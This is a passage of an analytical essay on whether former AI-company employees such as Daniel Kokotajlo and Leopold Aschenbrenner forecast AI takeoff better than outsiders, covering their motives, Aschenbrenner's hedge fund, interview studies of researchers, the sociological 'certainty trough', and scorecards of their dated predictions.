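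Kokotajlo could have signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, kept his shares and said nothing, which is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks he wrote *AI 2027* for money. Gyges largely agrees, and calls the shares incredibly weak evidence next to the rest of Kokotajlo's history with the company. Kokotajlo still has a reputation as a forecaster to protect, but that gives him a reason to be accurate as well as to seek attention.

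The refusal is a much weaker answer to the complaint about immersion. Gyges correctly replies that quitting over safety shows that Kokotajlo disagreed with OpenAI about at least one serious matter, and leaves his other assumptions as they were. Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, which is a more pressing reason to leave if AGI is close. His resignation is therefore evidence that he sincerely expected AGI soon, but not that he reached that view independently of his colleagues. However, colleagues can also share an assumption because they have all seen good evidence for it.

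### What former employees can say

Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit agreement, but the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied after he left. Because he hadn't agreed to a non-disparagement clause, he could criticize the company, for example by saying that he no longer trusted its leaders. He still couldn't reveal its confidential information, such as the results of experiments that would show how fast research was going.

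On 4 June 2024, the day Aschenbrenner released his essay, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, objected to these restrictions in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee at any company to sign by name.

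The signatories argued that AI companies know much about the abilities and risks of their systems that the public doesn't, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Without effective oversight, they said, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They considered whistleblower laws inadequate because these focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks aren't yet regulated. They asked companies to stop banning or punishing criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to let employees speak openly. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

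The letter supports the idea that insiders know things worth hearing. But its authors accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, which probably include much of what a takeoff forecast needs, such as how a lab divides its compute and how much faster its researchers work with an unreleased model. A company could agree to every request in the letter and often still keep these figures private. So former employees can tell the public more about whether they trust a company than about the figures that would settle an argument over takeoff speed.

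The exit agreements may also have skewed which former employees the public heard from. Those who signed could praise OpenAI but not criticize it, and the critics who spoke freely were people like Kokotajlo who had been willing to risk a fortune. Neither group is likely to be typical of those who left.

### Aschenbrenner's few hundred people

Aschenbrenner also left OpenAI after a dispute, but he relies more openly on his background. When he claims to be among the few hundred people who understand what is coming, he treats membership of a social circle as a qualification.

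An AI governance expert quoted in Goldman (2025), *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, said Aschenbrenner had taken what was already common wisdom inside the labs and packaged it well. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and Aschenbrenner's former roommate, told Goldman that the essay crystallized what many researchers had felt. Douglas meant this as praise, but both remarks suggest that the few hundred people had been listening to one another. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a few hundred forecasters who had worked separately.

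The claim is also awkward for outsiders to dispute, because anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close can seem to lack situational awareness. In Aschenbrenner's defense, small groups are sometimes right before everyone else. He compares the situation to early 2020, when a few people understood how quickly COVID would spread. He also bases much of his case on published trends, which readers outside San Francisco can check.

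*The AI guys meet national security*, a Substack essay from June 2024, suggests that Aschenbrenner's omissions reflect his immersion in the AI industry. He expects companies to build trillion-dollar computing clusters and American electricity production to grow by tens of percent within about five years. That would require permits and environmental approvals and could raise antitrust problems, but he assumes most of these obstacles will give way once people see what is at stake. The essay attributes this to "tunnel vision" among AI developers, though it describes him as sincere and says that speaking out seems to have hurt his career. Its criticism is persuasive about politics, which working at a lab does little to teach. The essay also dismisses superintelligence by 2030 as overwhelmingly unlikely, even though its author admits to being least qualified to judge the technology.

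### The Situational Awareness fund

Aschenbrenner launched his hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, alongside the essay. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, the fund started with roughly $225 million from backers including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. It mostly bought shares in companies that supply the AI boom, such as chipmakers, data center operators and power producers. In March, Fortune (2026) described the portfolio as a bet that electricity and computing capacity would be the real bottlenecks, also a theme of the essay.

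Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, profits if other investors come to share his expectations. He acknowledged this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." The fund's website mentions his job at OpenAI and directs visitors to his writing. The job makes his essay more credible, and the essay attracts investors. Because the fund appeared two months after OpenAI fired him, some former colleagues speculated that he had begun preparing it while he worked there.

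Aschenbrenner's friends see the fund as proof that he means what he says. Douglas told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was backing his views with his own money and trying to earn a credible voice in finance. A spokesperson said he had almost all of his net worth in the fund. He also seems to have held the views before he started it, since a former OpenAI employee remembered him giving a company-wide talk that previewed themes of the essay. So the fund probably didn't create his beliefs, though it would make them expensive to give up.

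Forecasters who invest in their own forecasts lose money on some mistakes, a risk most forecasters don't take. But the returns of Aschenbrenner's fund are a poor test of his forecast because they also depend on how much the fund borrowed, as July 2026 showed. The fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, according to Roytburg's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026). When chip and data center shares fell, lenders demanded more collateral and the fund had to sell shares, which pushed prices down further. It sold most of its public shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, at more than 10 percent below market value. Aschenbrenner told investors that the portfolio had lost 67 percent in July but was still up 80 percent for the year, according to Sen and Saini (2026).

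Stanciuc argues that heavy borrowing caused the fund's bad month and that the thesis may still be right. That seems fair, but by the same reasoning, the fund's gains don't show that the thesis is right. Memory chip makers can do very well even if AI never automates AI research, and their shares can crash even if AI does automate it a year later.

The fund may matter more for Aschenbrenner's policy advice than for his predicted dates. The pause he argued against would probably have hurt the companies he later invested in. Several former OpenAI researchers complained to Goldman about this side of his work. One said many people agreed with his arguments but disapproved of stoking a race with China or raising money from excitement about AGI. Another thought he had either stopped worrying about existential risk or was "arguably being disingenuous". It is also possible that he expects AI to be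 both dangerous and profitable and thinks staying out of the market would make nobody safer.

Aschenbrenner's interests have changed since he wrote the essay. By November 2026 the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, with about $5 billion of the total in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. He was discussing borrowing again and raising more money. Roytburg reports that he was about to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's CEO, and that he had hosted happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Friendships like these can keep a former insider well informed for years after he leaves. The fund acquired its Anthropic stake after he published the essay, so the stake can't have influenced what he wrote then, but it is a good reason for caution about anything he writes on Anthropic now.

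### Where motives matter

An author's motives matter most when readers have to take his word for something. Aschenbrenner's estimate of how much compute the labs could save, for example, rests partly on what colleagues told him. Readers can't interview those colleagues or find out whether others disagreed, so it is sensible to consider who his friends are and what he stood to gain. His motives matter less for his figures on the growth of training compute, because anyone can compare those with public estimates.

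Much of *AI 2027* falls between testimony and calculation. The authors say they imagined OpenBrain's lead, for example. Kokotajlo's career is a reason to examine that choice more closely and to ask what would happen if two or three companies were level with each other, but readers can't infer the answer from his career.

Sceptics have interests too. The rival traders who worked out what Aschenbrenner's fund owned in July 2026 bet against AI shares, but that didn't make them wrong about the price of memory chips. Gyges accepts that people can be right for bad reasons, and most of "AGI: Probably Not 2027" is about the scenario's details.

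One of those details led to a more useful exchange than the argument over loyalties did. Gyges thought the claim that OpenBrain's algorithmic progress becomes 50 percent faster meant faster than its competitors' progress, but a commenter pointed out that it meant faster than OpenBrain's own progress would be without AI. Gyges admitted the mistake but still doubted that coding assistants could speed up research that much so soon. Measuring researchers' work with and without the assistants could show whether they do, and Kokotajlo's shares wouldn't affect the result.

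## Interviews comparing researchers inside and outside the companies

Severin Field's *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) describes interviews that allow a rough comparison of researchers inside and outside AI companies. If working at one of these companies changes what people expect from AI, the two groups should answer the same questions differently. Field and two colleagues invited 182 AI researchers to discuss research automation and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a frontier AI company, four had left one, and nine were academics. The other five worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

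Earlier interview studies were too small to compare groups like these. Owen interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* draws on conversations with five.

### A clear path or major obstacles

The groups differed most clearly on what it would take to automate AI research. Most current company employees thought steady improvements to existing methods would be enough. The academics' answers varied more, and several thought the field still needed a conceptual breakthrough. Most participants from nonprofits and the rest of industry also expected major obstacles. The four former employees disagreed with one another. Of the 21 people who gave Field a clear answer, 12 expected current scaling trends to continue until AI could match the labor of human researchers.

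Where researchers worked did not reliably predict their opinions. A professor gave one of the most confident accounts, imagining AI searching through all the settings that affect how a model turns out and seeing no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. A doctoral student at Stanford doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, saying that even people can't recognize such ideas in advance. A researcher at a frontier company criticized the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected the change to be gradual and easy to observe. Someone can believe there is a clear path to automated research without expecting anything like the events of September 2027 in *AI 2027*.

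Fifteen participants, both optimists and skeptics, distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and many of them expected the second to be harder for AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors make the same distinction when they treat research taste as the last part of the job to be automated, so this part of their scenario evidently didn't require experience at OpenAI.

But the participants' agreement with *AI 2027* isn't fully independent of it. The fourth question was whether they had read the scenario and how it compared with what they expected, and the interviewer described it to anyone who hadn't read it. The questions about feedback loops, an intelligence explosion and whether companies would hide their best models came afterward. An academic who had never thought about a takeoff inside a company would therefore have heard a version of Kokotajlo's scenario before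 giving an opinion on the idea.

### Risk, secrecy and compute

The participants agreed more about the danger of automated AI research than about how it would unfold. By Field's count, 20 of the 25 ranked it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would make other risks worse, for example by giving people less time to prepare for AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth. At least seven of those 16 worked or had worked outside academia, since the sample included only nine academics.

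Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some participants saw the compute shortage as an engineering problem that companies would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier to a takeoff. Aschenbrenner had also called experimental compute the most important bottleneck.

Seventeen participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their strongest systems for internal use, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. In 12 interviews, people said a company wouldn't want to sell its competitors a tool that speeds up AI research. In 10, they pointed out that compute used to serve customers isn't available for research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case selling access to the model would be a poor use of the chips.

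Others thought secrecy would cost too much. A startup founder said that labs need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue to get it. A researcher at a frontier company saw "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because the labs know so little about fields other than AI. The same researcher thought that if a company kept such a system to itself, "the FBI would raid them". At least one current insider therefore expected the US government to act faster and more forcefully than it does in *AI 2027*.

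One of the four former employees held a view much closer to the scenario's. This person worried that the first developer to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the future of the technology. Field counted six participants who expected a winner-take-all contest of this kind, so the worry wasn't limited to people who had left a lab. Still, the interview is a rare example of a lesser-known former insider reasoning from a single company's lead.

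### Two workplace cultures

Everyone interviewed from a frontier company had thought about AI improving itself and reported regular discussions of it at work. Their leaders raised the subject and encouraged staff to think about it. One employee was impressed by how openly they talked about the dangers. Professors and students who raised it in a university department could expect a less welcoming response. One participant said academics risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another thought they might lose funding.

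Participants gave sensible reasons for both attitudes. AI researchers have made grand promises for decades and often failed to keep them, and peer reviewers reward people who find faults. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work also described academic skepticism as cultural: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." Company staff, by contrast, remember what AI could do two and four years ago, and the mistaken arguments that it would soon stop improving. One participant who made this point thought the biggest difference was "just having first-person experience of how fast things have gone".

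Researchers inside the companies had watched one objection after another fail, which was real evidence for taking the next one less seriously. But outsiders saw most of the same progress some months later, when the models came out. The failed objections, as participants described them, were about whether AI would keep getting better. A takeoff requires more than continued improvement, and nobody at a lab had seen one by September 2025.

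Field sorts the reasons participants suspected for the disagreement between the two groups into three explanations. People who believe in the technology, including "deep believers" from academia, are more likely to join a company that builds it. Company staff are closer to the progress. Companies also depend on investors, which gives them a strong reason to exaggerate. These explanations correspond closely to the selection, access and interest that might influence a former employee's forecast. The descriptions of office life are also evidence of immersion, since participants said that their colleagues tended to think as they did. The seven employees' opinions are therefore not fully independent, because they talk to like-minded people every day, with their bosses' encouragement.

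Academics can be influenced by their peers too. If a young researcher risks ridicule for taking an intelligence explosion seriously, then public skepticism from universities is partly a result of social pressure. The promise of anonymity in the interviews should have reduced this pressure, which makes the academics' doubts in this study more credible than the same doubts expressed at a conference.

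Reports from other countries complicate the idea that working near advanced AI makes people expect a takeoff. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, didn't think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese AI companies weren't dreaming of taking over the world: "They just want to use AI to make some money." Participants familiar with Germany and Britain described similar skepticism there, and one doctoral student contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". If employees of Chinese labs build advanced models without expecting a takeoff, living in San Francisco may matter more than working at a lab. But the evidence is only a few remarks, and the evidence about China is mostly one professor's impression.

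The division between companies and universities may have narrowed since the interviews. ICLR 2026, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was co-written by the academics Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Barto, Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others. They write that preliminary evidence, some of it mixed, suggests an intelligence explosion is possible. However, people who agree to write a paper together are a poor sample of their professions, and Bengio had already commented on drafts of *AI 2027*.

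Field reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a statement warning that the companies "could be close to automating AI research". This makes it harder to dismiss the seven employees in the study as eccentrics. It doesn't show which explanation for their view is right, because selection, closeness to the work and financial interest would each lead employees to sign.

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, concluded that new data may not resolve experts' disagreement about research automation, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, a company researcher who sees AI writing most of a lab's code can take it as a sign that AI will eventually do the rest of the research, while an academic who thinks the hard part is having good ideas can accept the same fact without changing position.

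### How far to trust 25 interviews

About one in seven invited researchers took part. People who consider automated AI research a silly topic were probably less willing to discuss it, which would inflate the share who called it a severe risk. The study also recruited partly through a network of AI safety researchers, and a training program for such researchers funded it. But the interviewer looked for contrarians and ended each interview by asking who might see things differently.

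It is less clear how this affected the comparison between groups. Academics who come from a safety network are likely to take a takeoff more seriously than other academics, so the gap between companies and universities could be wider than the interviews suggest. But if the company employees who agreed to talk were also unusually worried about AI, the study overstates how convinced company staff are, and the gap could be narrower.

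The counting also introduces uncertainty. One person devised the categories, and a language model helped sort the transcripts into them. Nobody checked whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. The results suggest that the sorting affects the counts. The study reports that 20 of 25 people ranked automated research among the most severe and urgent risks, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, read one of the study's charts as showing only 14 who considered it a serious or primary risk.

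The study's headline figure on secrecy is that 17 of 25 participants expected the strongest systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments. Field later wrote that of the 20 who addressed the question clearly, ten expected companies to keep the strongest systems internal, four expected public release, and the rest expected some mixture, such as selling a weaker version. The 17 probably include most of those who expected a mixture. Including them is reasonable, but a company that sells a weaker model every few months is less secretive than OpenBrain in early 2027. Other researchers won't be able to recount, because the interviewer promised participants to delete even the anonymized transcripts at the end of the research.

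The finding that current employees were more likely than academics to see a clear path probably holds despite these problems, because it matches what participants from both groups said about their workplaces. The finding about former employees is much weaker because it rests on four people, so one person changing their mind would move the result by 25 percentage points.

### The certainty trough

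An older idea from the sociology of technology gives a reason to expect former employees to differ from current ones. In *The Certainty Trough*, Donald MacKenzie (1998) asked how people's confidence in a technology depends on how closely they know it. He thought the pattern was more complicated than confidence simply falling with distance from the technology.

Mackenzie had studied nuclear missiles, and a reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), uses them to explain the pattern. The people who produced the knowledge about a missile's accuracy were often rather unsure of it. People who only relied on their results were surer. People alienated from the missile program were the least sure, such as the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, who made the missiles' doubtful accuracy an issue in his 1964 campaign. On a graph of uncertainty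 against distance from the work, the line starts fairly high, dips into the trough for the committed people one step away, and climbs to its highest point among the critics.

If the same pattern holds at an AI company, the researchers who run experiments would have more doubts about a takeoff than committed colleagues who mainly hear about the results. Kokotajlo, who worked in governance, fits the second group fairly well, since he would have depended on technical colleagues for much of what he knew about the models. Aschenbrenner worked on a technical team but also relied partly on what colleagues told him. By this reasoning, both might have been surer of a fast takeoff than the people whose experiments they extrapolated from.

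Contrary to the graph's prediction, leaving the companies did not move these former employees toward the critics' end, where people doubt the technology most. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, is a more recent example. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon no longer trusted the companies but still thought they might well succeed. These former employees distrust the companies because they believe in the technology, unlike Goldwater, who distrusted both the missile program and the missiles.

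An objection in the reading group's post explains the difficulty: the graph uses one axis for both how near people are to the work and whose side they are on. For missiles, the two were correlated well enough to draw a line. A former AI employee could be a producer of knowledge because of past work, a committed believer one step away, or an alienated critic, depending on which part of the person's history the graph is supposed to show.

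Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modelers, found other problems with the certainty trough. Producers and users were hard to tell apart, and the modelers were sometimes worse than users at seeing the flaws in their own models. Both points apply to AI companies, whose researchers use the models they build to write code for the next ones. So even if the people running the experiments turned out to be less sure of a takeoff than Kokotajlo, they wouldn't necessarily be better judges of it.

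How certain experts sound also depends on their audience. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) compared statements about models of Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. A scientific paper reported that one model could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. A government review completed a year later, which shared an author with the paper, said results for individual farms were so uncertain that they were of limited use. Likewise, an AI researcher whose opinion hasn't changed might express more doubt in an anonymous interview than in an essay meant to alarm policymakers in Washington.

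In the 2025 interviews, the people closest to the models were the most likely to see a clear path, but this does not necessarily contradict the trough. The study mostly recorded what people expected, not how sure they were, and an academic can be quite certain that the obstacles are large. It also put all seven current employees in one group, although the trough predicts a difference within a company between those who train the models and those who plan around them.

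For the same reasons, the study can't show where former employees would fall. The four disagreed about the path to automated research, which could reflect their old jobs, when or why they left, or chance. Researchers could improve on the study by asking people at the same company for probabilities, recording what work each of them does, and asking again after some have quit. Even a much larger set of interviews would show only how beliefs differ between groups. To find out which group is right, researchers would have to score each group's predictions against what happened.

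## How the insiders' forecasts have scored

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both gave dates for their predictions, so readers can already check some of them. Kokotajlo's record is longer and starts before he worked at OpenAI.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is the most systematic check of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and covers its chapters on 2022, 2023 and 2024. The evaluator found 35 claims specific enough to grade and judged 19 completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven completely wrong. Kokotajlo's accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine claims right for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024.

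Counting correct predictions favors safe ones, so the evaluator also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already common knowledge) to 5 (no trend to go on). Some of the claims Kokotajlo got right were difficult. A year before ChatGPT's release, he wrote that by 2023 AI companies would recoup their training costs within about a year, that the models of 2024 wouldn't be much bigger than those of 2023, and that the largest training run would by then use about 5 × 10^25 operations. The claims he got completely wrong were all at least moderately speculative. He thought excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024 as they ran out of new users, and that a wave of new factories would end the chip shortage. Seven factories did open between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

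The evaluator's impression was that Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on claims about society, and somewhat underestimated what AI would be able to do. The misses that Astral Codex Ten listed mostly fit this description.

The evaluator spent about an hour on the grades, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several of them after showing them to Lifland, by then Kokotajlo's co-author. Still, a stricter grader would have to reverse many of the grades to make the record look poor, especially since Kokotajlo had presented the story as just one way things might go. But he wrote it before he joined OpenAI, so he didn't learn the skill it shows there.

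### *Situational Awareness* after two years

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) breaks Aschenbrenner's essay into eight predictions. As of mid-2026, it rated three as on track, one as wrong, and four as still open or too far off to grade. Its creator drafted it with a lot of help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and runs a website with up-to-date scores.

Aschenbrenner's most accurate forecasts were about the inputs to AI. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency have each grown roughly threefold a year, as he projected, and companies have invested more than he expected. He also predicted that models would outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, and the scorecard rates this as on track because models have done well on tests of professional tasks.

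Verdicts on these forecasts can go out of date quickly. Aschenbrenner had sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March 2026 the most generous estimate was about $60 billion, which looked like a clear miss. By July OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Combining the two companies is a generous test, since Anthropic, the larger earner, was at around $65 billion in September. But when revenue grows this fast, a forecast that is only a few months early can look wrong by almost half.

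The only claim rated "wrong" on the scorecard is that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade as American labs kept their best algorithms secret. By mid-2026 the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, and much cheaper. One commenter objected that investors were investing heavily in the leading companies, so they evidently believed those companies had a lasting advantage. The scorecard's creator accepted that "open source will fade" and "secrecy gives a lasting advantage" are separate claims, and defended the verdict only on the first. The second matters more to Aschenbrenner's policy advice. If anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, guarding the labs' secrets may delay the United States' rivals but doesn't keep the technology from them.

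His most important prediction, that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, was still unresolved at the time of the scorecard. No AI had shown that it could carry out research from start to finish on its own, but the prediction had eighteen months left to come true.

### The AI Futures Project grades itself

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an early outside check of *AI 2027* from autumn 2025, found that events were running only about a month late, though it warned that the first predictions were also the easiest to verify. A month's delay is significant because the scenario was only six months old. Events that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had expected by the end of August took until the end of September, so five months of predicted progress took six, a pace of about 83 percent.

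Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) did a fuller version of this calculation in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measurable prediction they estimated a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. One of the worst results was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. They had predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion.

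A simple average of all 15 predictions gave a pace of 75 percent, but seven of them were about compute, which had grown mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own work, preferred a less favorable method. They averaged within each category first, so that compute counted only once, which lowered the result to roughly 65 percent.

They graded themselves more leniently on time horizons, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The graph they originally published contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model behind it. They reported both figures and described progress as on pace with the model. A stricter grader would probably have used the published curve.

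*AI 2027* places the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence between January and December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65 percent of the scenario's speed, dividing those intervals by 0.65 gives about 32 and 49 months, so the takeoff would last from about December 2027 to May 2029. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that, on preliminary analysis of newer data, the pace was more like 75 percent. At that pace the intervals would be about 28 and 43 months, and the takeoff would last from about August 2027 to November 2028.

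This calculation assumes that the takeoff will happen and that the pace will stay the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, and with that adjustment their estimate at 65 percent became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. They had dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the improvement may partly reflect a different set of questions. Their biggest error was about how much the American public would care about AI. They thought AI had become more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it. A commenter replied that their impression came from the sort of people they know, and one of the team agreed that, other things being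 equal, readers should trust the survey.

The newsletter Second Thoughts made a more serious objection. Nearly everything in *AI 2027* depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and by the team's own estimate that speedup had grown at only 17 percent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was so low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point. In an invented example, the team believes in April 2025 that AI is making research 20 percent faster and predicts 50 percent by the following February. It later decides that the true figures were zero in April and 25 percent in February. Measured from the original starting point, the speedup has grown by five of the predicted 30 points, or 17 percent, although it really grew by 25 points. The reply is a good one, but it also means that in early 2025 the team overestimated how useful AI already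 was to researchers, which Kokotajlo, as a former lab employee, should have been better placed than most to judge.

### Forecasts that moved in both directions

The scenario's accuracy is an imperfect measure of the forecasters' accuracy, because they never thought the whole story was likely. Lifland told AXRP that he put the probability of the AI ending up with the particular goals it has in the scenario at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website reminding readers that their medians had been later than 2027. The medians are a better guide to what each forecaster believed, and they have moved a lot.

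The first big change to the forecasts moved them later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. This was in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Some newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast of the end of the world, and the team complained that the coverage contained substantial errors. Gary Marcus, who had commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, was delighted. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that "AGI ain't actually coming in 2027" and added that even Kokotajlo now doubted it would come this decade.

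Three months later the team moved its dates earlier again. It mostly tracks the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

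In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave reasons for the April change that people outside the AI companies could follow. Time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the bar for an Automated Coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. But they also gave some weight to the opinions of current insiders, researchers at AI companies who kept telling them, in public and in private, that automated research was coming even sooner than the team thought. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies believed this, it would be a good argument against it, so the fact that some researchers do believe it has to count for something.

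By August the team preferred a method based on how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Lifland and colleagues assumed that the amount by which this figure exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current figure at 2, an excess of 1, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20, an excess of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that is 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The fuller model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, gave him an earlier date. He then moved his median one month earlier still because *AI 2027* was scoring well.

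Three separate methods gave him nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for confidence. He and his co-authors admitted they might have unconsciously picked parameters that confirmed what they already believed.

The sharpest revision came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

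Their main reason was a report on Anthropic by METR, from which they inferred that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had assigned a probability of under 4 percent to a speedup that large by November. If the inference is right, their August forecast was far too cautious. But METR's own range was wide, and the model had assigned a much higher probability to a figure near the bottom of it.

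A speedup of 1.7 is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, according to Lifland and colleagues. They had lengthened their forecasts in December 2025 largely because they thought they had been too optimistic about the speedup, and it was their lowest-scoring prediction in February. Their original prediction may have been roughly right.

They published the November update in a hurry, warned that the modeling might contain errors, and couldn't confidently explain why the old model had failed. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but worried that people were overreacting. He also wondered why it had taken an outside evaluator to persuade them of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress.

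### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Two authors' records mean little without a comparison. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly expected advances too early, though not by much. Someone who took their predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months instead would have done well.

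Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. One question asked how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert said 60 percent by 2040, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 percent a year. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems in September 2026, a year after the survey.

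The LEAP experts were optimistic compared with their field. More than 1,000 AI researchers had answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median date was about 2054. Todd had given the event a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, and Marcus had dismissed that forecast as "pure fantasy".

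Revenue was less of a surprise, but the forecasts were still too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that figure by July. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd nevertheless counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts overall.

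Forecasters didn't always underestimate AI. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. Most of the people Todd compared were also right to expect little visible effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. His ranking covers a period in which AI capabilities mostly beat expectations, which makes optimists look good. The deadlines for the company leaders' boldest claims haven't passed yet. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave the company some credit for committing to a prediction but explained why it would probably fail.

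### Did working at OpenAI help?

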